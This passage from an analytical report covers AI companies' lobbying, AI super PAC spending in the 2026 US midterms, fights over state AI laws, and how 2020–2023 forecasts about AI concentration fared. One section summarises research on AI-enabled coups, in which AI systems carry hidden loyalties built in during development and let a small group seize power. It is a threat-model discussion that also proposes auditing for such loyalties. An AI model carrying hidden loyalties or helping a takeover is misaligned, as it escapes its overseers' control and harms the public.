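| OpenAI | none reported | about $3 million | $2.2 million (first half) |

The 2025 totals for the five largest companies come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Most of the 2026 figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

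Lobbying spending by the largest companies grew far less than their AI business did. Amazon spent slightly less in 2025 than in 2020, and Microsoft spent about the same in both years. Meta spent $19 million to $20 million a year from 2020 to 2023 and about $24 million in 2024. In 2025 it spent more than any other company. The share spent on AI is unknown because companies report one total for all subjects. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) points out that the large technology companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes and privacy.

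Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and OpenAI spent about as much. In 2025 the two together spent around $6 million, less than a quarter of Meta's total, although they now collect more than half of what customers pay for generative AI. They could easily afford to spend more. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 17 cents on lobbying for every $1,000 of its revenue.

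Nvidia's lobbying budget grew sevenfold in 2025, and the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes policy changes like this as rewards for the companies that spent most. But the reversal was also part of a wider negotiation with China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could speak to the president directly. American law generally requires people to register as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they work for a client. A chief executive who talks to the president a few times a year usually falls below that share, so lobbying records can omit a company's most valuable access.

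### How many organisations lobby on AI

OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, found that 460 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023, almost three times as many as in 2022, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) reports that OpenSecrets counted 648 in 2024. ABC News gives only 462 for that year, probably from an incomplete count. The consumer group Public Citizen used a different method and counted 272 clients in 2022 and 566 in 2023, The Hill reports.

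The longest series is a count of lobbyists in Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, which found that 1,311 people lobbied the federal government on AI in 2020 and 3,570 in 2025, a rise from 11% to 26% of all federal lobbyists. The count gives equal weight to a lobbyist who worked on AI once and one who worked on nothing else, so it is better evidence that AI became a common lobbying subject than that AI companies became dominant. Many of the organisations involved use AI or compete with its developers, and their interests often conflict.

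Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Fortune (2026) found that Alphabet and Meta accounted for 174 of them.

### The European register

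Organisations on the European Union's Transparency Register declare a yearly lobbying budget, usually as a range. In October 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the digital industry's entries and got €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta declared the most, at €10 million. The register does not separate AI from other subjects either. But the European Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, so Europe's records show some access that American ones do not.

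AI companies' lobbying in Europe had mixed results. OpenAI argued in 2022 that EU law should not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and the AI Act, adopted in 2024, did not. But the Act did create separate duties for developers of these models, despite objections from companies and the French and German governments. In November 2025, after more industry pressure, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses.

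### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

In the United States, AI money went into elections mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two opposing networks.

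| Network | Policy | Main known donors | Spending on federal races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation under a single national law | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | $37.3 million in 50 races |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards, more room for state laws | Anthropic and its employees | $23.3 million in 14 races by 22 October |

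Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million of the $80.8 million (93%) that Leading the Future's committees reported raising, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

Public First's money is harder to trace because its parent organisation, the nonprofit Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. The nonprofit says it has raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million on condition that none of it went to elections, but a gift for public education can still free other donors' money for campaigns. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists another $3.2 million that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five other employees gave directly to the super PACs.

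Leading the Future has a similar nonprofit, Build American AI. NOTUS explains that such groups can run ads about a candidate without reporting them as election spending if they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog has alleged that this breaks disclosure rules.

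By June 2026, groups favouring more safety regulation had outspent groups favouring less, by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to figures in Fortune (2026). Smaller groups also supported stricter rules, including You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, and the Guardrails Alliance, a self-described group of workers and activists. Meta set up its own committees for state elections with at least $65 million, but they had spent only $1.9 million by early summer, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

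The AI industry therefore did not act as a bloc, which makes it less likely that any one company could dictate the rules. But most of the known money on both sides came from a few companies and wealthy people. Anthropic's critics argue that the rules it supports would benefit its business.

### How the candidates did

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Alex Bores; Public First: $13.2 million for him | Bores lost |
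| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz; Public First: $0.9 million for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $0.6 million for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $0.6 million against Gabe Evans; You Can Push Back: $1 million for Manny Rutinel | Rutinel won |
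| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $1 million for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |

The race in New York was the most expensive. Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents. Leading the Future helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Bores therefore lost to another advocate of AI regulation, but the spending may have been meant to influence other races. White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

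A deterrent of this kind works by keeping politicians from proposing laws, so it would not show up in election results. It also depends on candidates believing that the money can beat them, and the November results weakened that belief. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews attacked her opponent for having the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline", and won by more than four percentage points.

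Overall win rates make the networks look more successful than they were. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). But a group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that reported winning 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Fairshake had spent about half of its money supporting candidates who lost.

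The AI networks mostly avoided close contests in the autumn. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

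Even a victory in a close race would be weak evidence that voters agreed with a network about AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the advertisements in the Illinois primaries mentioned the industry only occasionally and instead promised resistance to President Trump. The networks also chose their races, so comparing the candidates they backed with other candidates would not separate the effect of the money from the networks' skill at picking winners.

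Some donors seem to have wanted access more than a particular election result. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, both held safe seats, yet AI companies and executives gave about $109,000 directly to Johnson and $104,000 to Jeffries, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*.

### The attempt to block state AI laws

Congress has passed no general AI law, so American states have written most of the rules. Much of the industry wants one national framework to replace them. It argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China, according to The Next Web (2026).

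In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version used federal broadband money to pressure states into complying. Many state officials and child-safety groups objected, as did Amodei, who called the ban too blunt. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Republican leaders tried and failed to revive the ban that autumn through the annual defence bill.

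Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in 2026 Trump was still pushing for a federal law to override what he called "cumbersome" state laws, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026).

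| What much of the industry wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| A national law overriding state laws | Congress had passed none by July 2026 |
| Federal pressure on the states | Trump ordered it in December 2025 |
| A milder RAISE Act | New York's governor secured weaker reporting duties and smaller fines |

The industry did better with the president and governors than with Congress. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, then signed a narrower one in 2025 that Anthropic supported. New York's legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $30 million for later ones, but the final law lowered the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. CNBC reports that Leading the Future supported this final version while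 still campaigning against Bores for wanting a tougher one.

It is hard to know how much of this the companies caused. New York's governor may have weakened the bill because of lobbying, because she wanted it to match California's law, or both. Congress's failure to pass a federal law is also ambiguous, because it spares developers national rules but leaves state laws in force, which Leading the Future's donors dislike. Lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that lobbying had helped prevent federal regulation.

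The two sides' positions were also closer than their campaigns suggested. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that he could accept a federal law overriding state laws if it dealt with the problems comprehensively. By mid-2026 the White House had become more interested in regulating frontier models, as its order to Anthropic and its request to OpenAI showed.

### What voters want

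A Gallup poll found that 97% of Americans support regulating AI, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Support for regulation in general does not show which rules people want, since Leading the Future also says it favours some. But such broad support helps explain why 99 senators voted against banning state AI laws without national rules to replace them.

In a Pew survey in March 2026, about a third of Americans said data centres do more harm than good for the environment, energy costs and local quality of life. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the midterms. The number of federal lobbyists whose filings mentioned data centres had risen from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025, but federal lobbyists have little influence over local referendums.

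## How the forecasts of 2020 to 2023 turned out

Between 2020 and 2023 many people predicted who would end up controlling AI, and enough has happened since to check some of them. The ten predictions below come from academics, a regulator, company executives, an engineer and an investor. None included a probability and only one included a date, so each needs restating as a claim that a count or measurement could contradict.

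### Forecasts of concentration

The earliest of the ten, Ahmed and Wahed's *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), examined who publishes AI research, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. AI research began to need far more compute after 2012, when a model trained on graphics chips unexpectedly won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The paper used conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each group of firms or universities would have published at AI conferences without that change. Compared with these estimates, large technology firms published 44 more papers per conference each year, the top 50 universities published 40 more, and universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed concluded that "modern AI is being increasingly shaped by a small number of organizations".

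As a forecast, this means organisations with a lot of compute will keep crowding out most universities. In 2025, companies working alone produced 87 of the world's 95 notable models, and universities working alone produced one. The forecast looks right, but this is an easy test because a notable model usually takes more compute than a conference paper. An updated count of papers by university rank would be a harder test.

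Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, gave an economic reason to expect few developers at the frontier. They argued that the most capable models have "a tendency towards natural monopoly", which is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model costs the same however many customers it has, while answering one more question costs little. If a developer has fixed costs F and q customers, and serving each customer costs c, then

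average cost = F / q + c

and the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Vipra and Korinek expected one leading producer or a small number of them. Behind the frontier, they expected competition to be "quite intense".

The first prediction was partly right. The number of developers within three months of the frontier was one at the end of 2023, three at the end of 2025 and two in August 2026. The group stayed small but did not shrink to a monopoly. The second prediction was right. By August 2026, eleven developers were within a year of the frontier, and a price war in China had cut the price of using models by 92%.

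*AI Foundation Models* (2023), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a range of possible markets, from positive to concerning, without choosing among them. Its main warning, quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Initial Report on AI Foundation Models and Guiding Principles*, was that a handful of firms could use these models to "gain or entrench positions of market power". This forecast is too vague to score, because almost any later market would be consistent with "could". Cowen, Yakhno and Russell called the report too indecisive at the time, in *The shaky foundations of the UK’s AI response*.

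The CMA's list of open questions has held up better than its scenarios. For example, the CMA asked whether open-source models would remain a key part of the market. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the threats it identified included uncertain funding and restrictive licences. Meta later kept its best model closed, but Chinese companies kept releasing open-weight ones. In April 2024, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* took a slightly firmer position, saying that the sector was developing in ways that risked harming competition, partly because the same large companies were present at every stage of the supply chain.

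Anthropic's spring 2023 pitch to investors contained the boldest forecast, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which summarises a TechCrunch report on the pitch deck.

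Those later cycles have barely begun, but the evidence so far is against the forecast. Google had one of the three best models at the end of 2025, but eight months later it ranked fifth, behind two Chinese developers. Meta went from more than 15 months behind to within six months. Some readers took "anyone" to mean new entrants rather than existing rivals such as OpenAI. The forecast has done better on that reading, since no newcomer has taken the lead. In the deck, Anthropic also planned a model trained with about 10²⁵ operations, a scale meant to set it apart, but twelve developers had trained models that large by mid-2025.

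The last of these forecasts came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, in India in June 2023. Rajan Anandan, a former Google executive, asked what three very clever engineers with $10 million each could build, according to Analytics Drift. Most retellings leave out this question. Altman replied, in DailyAI's wording, "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models." He added that it was his listeners' job to try anyway. In 2025 Altman said people had taken the remark out of context, Storyboard18 reports, though he still thought staying at the frontier was expensive.

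The remark has held up as an answer to Anandan, because no team with so little money is known to have trained a frontier model. But it was wrong about start-ups in general, since Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot all became serious competitors. Anandan's budget would easily have covered the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.7 million chip-hours at a third of an H100's rated speed, which would cost $3 million to $5 million at $2 to $3 per chip-hour. However, a developer also has to pay for staff and for experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

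### Forecasts of diffusion

The best-known forecast on the other side is a memo that leaked from Google in May 2023. Fortune (2023) identifies its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, who had circulated it inside the company a month earlier. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, although they disagreed with it. Someone had leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, and within weeks hobbyists and university groups were adapting it on laptops. Sernau concluded that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out.

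Sernau's central prediction was that open-source alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its stance. Because the prediction had no deadline and depended on that condition, it can never be conclusively proved wrong. It had not come true by late 2026. The best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months that year, but even a short lag could mean a large gap in quality. In June 2026, according to yaroslavvb, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model scored 60.

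Sernau also thought that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one of comparable quality existed. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $105 billion. He was wrong if a free model four months behind counts as comparable; otherwise, his condition was never met and the prediction remains untested.

His most specific prediction failed. He called Meta "the one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its model for free and it could use their work in its own products. Meta's models accounted for 9% of business spending in mid-2025, and the company made its 2026 comeback with a closed model.

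The memo also collects early claims that small open models had caught up. Sernau described the best of them as "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". Open Assistant won 48.3% of human comparisons with ChatGPT, a gap of only 12 points on Arena's scale. Vicuna was said to match Google's Bard chatbot after $300 of training, but GPT-4 judged the comparison, and Sernau himself called the method suspect.

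Like Arena's votes, these comparisons were poor evidence of how well models answered hard questions. Vipra and Korinek cite research by Gudibande and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers did well on general questions but lacked its breadth and depth. Even so, the claims were roughly right about the original ChatGPT. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model released later in 2023, came within two ECI points of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, though GPT-4 was far ahead of both.

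Marc Andreessen made the broadest forecast of diffusion in June 2023, in an essay for his firm, a16z. He argued that a company maximises its profit by selling to the largest possible market, so AI would reach "ultimately everyone on the planet". He expected AI's makers to compete furiously and customers to "capture most of the generated value", which would spread wealth rather than centralise it.

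The forecasts of access and competition have held up well. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, most of them paying nothing, and Anthropic had to cut its prices. But Microsoft estimated that fewer than one in five working-age people used AI, and Andreessen did not say when the rest would start using it.

Whether customers capture most of the value is harder to test. It depends on how much more people would be willing to pay than they do, and neither company accounts nor user counts record that. A rough comparison is with Nvidia, which made about $120 billion in profit in the year to January 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users would together gain as much if it were worth $8.33 a month to each of them beyond what they pay:

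$120 billion / (1.2 billion × 12) = $8.33

That seems plausible, but nobody has established it. The forecast about wealth looks weaker. At the offer price, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held shares worth about $20 billion, and the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 had risen since ChatGPT appeared, partly because of AI. Users can gain a lot while wealth becomes more concentrated, a possibility Andreessen's argument leaves out.

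### The scores

| Forecaster | Testable claim | Result by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and Wahed | Compute shuts most universities out of leading research | Universities alone made 1 of 95 notable models in 2025 | Right |
| Vipra and Korinek | One or very few developers lead | Two within three months of the frontier in August | Partly right |
| Vipra and Korinek | Competition is intense behind the frontier | Eleven within a year, falling prices | Right |
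| CMA | A handful of firms could entrench their power | Almost any result would fit | Too vague |
| Anthropic | Nobody catches the leaders of 2025 and 2026 | Google overtaken, Meta back in the leading group | Wrong so far |
| Altman | Start-ups cannot compete in training | True of tiny budgets, false of well-funded start-ups | Partly right |
| Sernau | Open models eclipse OpenAI | About four months behind closed models | Wrong so far |
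| Sernau | Meta is the clear winner | Fell far behind, then closed its best model | Wrong |
| Early open-model projects | Small open models match closed ones | Close to the first ChatGPT, far from GPT-4 | Partly right |
| Andreessen | AI reaches everyone, and wealth does not centralise | Wide and growing access, larger fortunes at the top | Partly right |

Neither the forecasts of concentration nor those of diffusion were clearly more accurate. Each group includes one forecast that was right and two that were partly right, if Vipra and Korinek's second prediction counts as diffusion. The confident claims were the least accurate. Vipra and Korinek did best because they expected different outcomes at the frontier and behind it.

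### Cost and the cloud

Those who expected concentration were right that frontier AI would become more expensive. The hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), in line with its earlier projection. Anthropic's 2023 pitch of $1 billion over 18 months seemed enormous at the time, but the company spent nearly ten times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

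The forecasts were less accurate about how developers would spend their money. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that the compute for training large models doubled every ten months. At that rate, a developer that needed 10²⁵ operations to train a model in April 2023 would have needed 1.6 × 10²⁶ by August 2026. Yet most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Much of the extra spending went on experiments and on serving customers.

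The theory of natural monopoly assumes that serving customers is cheap. When it is expensive, the largest developer's cost advantage is proportionally smaller. Suppose two developers each have fixed costs of $1 billion, and one has 40 million customers while the other has 10 million. If serving a customer costs $5, their average costs are $30 and $105, a ratio of 3.5. If serving a customer costs $100, the averages are $125 and $200, and the ratio drops to 1.6. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users in 2025, so the leader's cost advantage was probably smaller than the theory implied. Demand also grew, with OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate rising fiftyfold between the start of 2024 and August 2026, and a larger market can cover the fixed costs of more developers.

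Vipra and Korinek also foresaw AI developers' dependence on cloud companies. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and Google was Anthropic's preferred one. Both developers now rent from several providers, so they depend less on any single one, but they need far more capacity from cloud companies as a group.

But owning chips did not guarantee a lead in research. Ahmed and Wahed quote a 2019 New York Times article that predicted the "haves" of AI research would be mainly Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook. All four became major owners of AI chips, but in August 2026 the leading two developers were OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent theirs. Vipra and Korinek thought that private data from emails, searches and videos would also favour the large technology companies. Google and Meta have more of this data than almost anyone, and both were behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

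### Imitation, China and changing leaders

Sernau was right that researchers take ideas with them when they leave a company and that competitors could learn from a model's published answers, but his critics were also right that a few hundred dollars of extra training would not make a small model as capable as a large one. Neither side anticipated that well-funded companies would repeat the leaders' advances within months and then give the results away.

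The open-weight models that came closest to the frontier were giant models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, was the largest open-weight model when it was announced. Sernau had advised against building such models. He thought that they were slowing Google down and that quick work on small models would win in the long run.

No Chinese developer appears in Sernau's account of the open-source movement or in Vipra and Korinek's discussion of the main companies. Andreessen did warn that China's government would spread its AI around the world through telephone networks, loans and consumer apps, but he did not foresee that foreign companies would choose to download Chinese models and run them on their own machines.

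The forecasters also tended to assume that the leader in 2023 would stay ahead. OpenAI received the most spending from businesses that year, but Anthropic had overtaken it by the end of 2025. Vipra and Korinek came closest to expecting this, arguing that an early lead would last only if the leader kept spending heavily on products and distribution. ChatGPT still led among consumer chatbots, where habit matters more.

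Andreessen, like Vipra and Korinek, feared that large companies would use regulation to keep smaller rivals out. Little of this had happened in the United States by late 2026. Congress had passed no general AI law, New York's RAISE Act applies only to large developers, and the government's harshest action forced Anthropic, a leading developer, to withdraw its models. Licensing could still favour companies with the staff and contacts to deal with officials.

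### Choosing forecasts after the fact

These ten forecasts are a poor sample of what people expected, because most are remembered for being blunt or for coming from someone important. Blunt forecasts are more likely to fail, so the list probably makes forecasters in general look less accurate than they were.

The verdicts also depend on judgement. Counting the four "partly right" forecasts as right raises the total from two out of ten to six. The choice of test matters as much. The natural monopoly forecast looks good if the test counts developers within three months of the frontier, but bad if it counts those within a year. Both counts were available before the scoring began.

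Several forecasters also had something to gain. Altman was discouraging competitors, Anthropic was raising money, Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Sernau wanted Google to change its strategy. Forecasts like these can change what happens. For example, a warning about monopoly may lead a regulator to prevent one, which makes the warning look mistaken.

A fair comparison of the two sides would need many forecasts, collected in advance, each with a deadline and a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

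(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 90% to an event that happened scores 0.01, and someone who gave 90% to one that did not scores 0.81. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. None of the ten forecasts can be scored this way. A dull prediction in 2023 that a few companies would stay some months ahead of a growing group of followers would have beaten most of them.

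## How the two camps read the record

Writers who have argued about AI and power since 2024 rarely dispute each other's figures. Most accept that rivals trail the best models by months, that about a billion people use chatbots, and that the ranking of the leading companies keeps changing. They disagree about whether AI on balance concentrates power, as the centralization camp holds, or spreads it, as the diffusion camp holds. Some writers fear companies and others fear governments, and several of the best-known fit neatly into neither camp.

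### Arguments from what companies already own

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, bases its case mainly on who controls AI now. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that companies, employers and governments use AI on people as well as selling it to them, so a count of willing users leaves out people whom AI screens for a job or a benefit. The ownership figures support the institute's case, since five companies hold about 71% of the world's AI compute. But the three largest cloud providers' share of the market has barely changed in five years, and many of OpenAI's business customers left for Anthropic. One reply is that those customers moved from one closed developer to another, and both rent their chips from the same few companies.

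In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that a handful of private companies increasingly decide, in the name of safety, who can do research at the frontier and which parts of the technology the rest of society can see. Anthropic's decision not to release Claude Mythos 5 publicly fits that description. Konwinski accepts that misuse is a critical problem but thinks the debate about it has crowded out the question of how power is distributed.

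Another argument compares AI with earlier computers, which shrank from the mainframes of the 1960s to desktop machines that individuals could own. *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI is moving the other way, into ever larger data centres, because developers improve models by adding compute, data and power. This is true of frontier models, but the compute needed for any fixed level of ability keeps falling, so models that match last year's frontier are smaller and cheaper. Which trend matters more depends on whether people need the best model or only a good one.

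### Arguments from what AI could do next

Today's market shares matter much less to writers who expect AI to replace most human workers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the starkest case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country has so far needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and those people can refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do their jobs would not need them. The systems might be openly loyal to the head of a government or company, or have a hidden loyalty built in during development. A small group might also have exclusive access to the strongest systems.

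Exclusive access to frontier AI is only one of the routes to seizing power that Davidson and colleagues describe, so having several developers near the frontier does not rule out the threat. For example, a president who controls the army could replace its soldiers with AI that other countries also have. The threat can come from a state or a company, and the paper's proposed remedies include sharing the strongest capabilities among several parties and auditing systems for hidden loyalties.

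Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the diffusion camp's best-known figures, has made a similar point about employees. In *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast No Priors, he said he did not know how much influence a developer's staff would have once the stakes were high. He had also warned researchers at OpenAI that if they succeeded, they would have built automation for the chief executive or the board and would all be out of a job.

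Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the same reasoning to whole economies in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the resource curse, in which some oil-rich governments tend to neglect their people because their income doesn't depend on the population. Since the industrial revolution, states and companies have needed healthy, educated workers, which has given them a reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine argue that AI able to do all work would remove that reason. Drago expects the outcome to be locked in within one to five years of AI becoming better, cheaper, faster and more reliable than people at most economic activity.

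In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as ordinary incentives lead organisations to hand one task after another to AI. This would require neither a plotter nor a sudden breakthrough. Wide diffusion would not prevent the loss, and could be how it happens. Kulveit and colleagues are unusual members of the centralization camp because they describe people in general losing power without it necessarily concentrating in one company.

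Proponents of both arguments have to explain why so little has happened to jobs. In the winter of 2025–26, about 96% of American firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their employment. Drago and Laine can reply that their theory concerns AI that does most work, which today's AI doesn't. That reply is fair, but it means that present employment figures can hardly count against the theory. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, also depend on the assumption that technical progress continues without interruption.

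### The case for diffusion

In *Power to the people* (2025), Karpathy argues that individuals gain the most from chatbots, which know a little about everything. Electricity, computers and the internet reached governments and companies before individuals, but chatbots reached individuals first, cheaply and in their own languages. A company already employs lawyers, programmers and analysts, so a chatbot that is fairly good at all their jobs makes it only slightly better at what it already does. An individual, who is an expert in one thing at most, can now write an app or make sense of a contract. Large organisations also have to deal with old software, security rules and internal politics, and a single serious error can do them great harm.

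Karpathy's claim is about benefit, while the business surveys measure adoption, so the higher rate of AI use among large American firms (about 41% in autumn 2026, compared with 23% of the smallest) doesn't necessarily contradict him. People with the most valuable work choose the strongest models more often, which is harder to reconcile with his claim.

In August 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House adviser on AI, argued that competition between developers had contradicted the prediction in "Doomer narratives" that one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind. He wrote that the leading models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were specialising in different skills. He added that five American companies were competing at the frontier, and that open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. The blog Marginal Revolution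 reproduced his post in *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

Sacks most fears a union of corporate and state power that leads to censorship, and he thinks having several strong companies makes this harder. But in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to restrict a third, although the two companies were competing fiercely. Competition gives customers alternatives, but it does not stop a government from pressuring every supplier it can reach. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded are better protection against such pressure.

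Princeton's Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor belong to this camp for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its largest effects to take decades. They expect people and organisations to stay in control because a new capability has to become a product, and users and institutions then have to change how they work. Each step gives society a chance to intervene. They don't claim that power will spread by itself. They think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality and concentrated power are more important risks than a machine takeover.

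*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike anything before it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power come from regulation, institutions and the physical world, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. The two camps therefore disagree about how strong those limits are, and slow adoption so far is only indirect evidence of their strength.

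### Does safety require central control?

The writers also disagree about whether governments and companies should restrict the most capable models. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the normal-technology view of jobs. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), he concludes that AI is abnormal and suggests that dangerous abilities may justify stopping companies from selling some products.

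Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that nuclear controls work, to some extent, because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent, so restrictions on the best models would gain a few months at most. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, require licences for new releases and perhaps limit where researchers could travel. They prefer resilience, which means helping hospitals, schools and power grids withstand attacks from any source. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and they have become mainly defensive tools.

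They concede that this earlier transition was rough. Teenagers brought down major websites, and many public services are still poorly defended. But part of their warning about state power soon came true. When they wrote, the June 2026 order on early government access was still a rumour. Within weeks, the US government was deciding which American models foreigners could use.

Drago and Laine, who expect concentration by default, share much of this distrust. They criticise the campaign group PauseAI's proposal for a global body with power over AI training, and they want democratic institutions to come closer to ordinary people as AI grows stronger. Their remedies are therefore similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's, although their forecasts are very different.

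Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also combines the two positions. *I support it only if it's open source* (2025) starts from the centralization camp's worry that only the rich and powerful will get radical new technologies, such as life-extending treatments. He therefore supports these technologies only if they are open. For AI, this solves only part of the problem, because running a very large open-weight model still takes expensive chips. The investor Ben Horowitz likewise presents open models as a guard against domination by a few laboratories (*Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). His firm, a16z, invests in many AI companies, so it has a financial interest in the outcome.

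### Short capability lags

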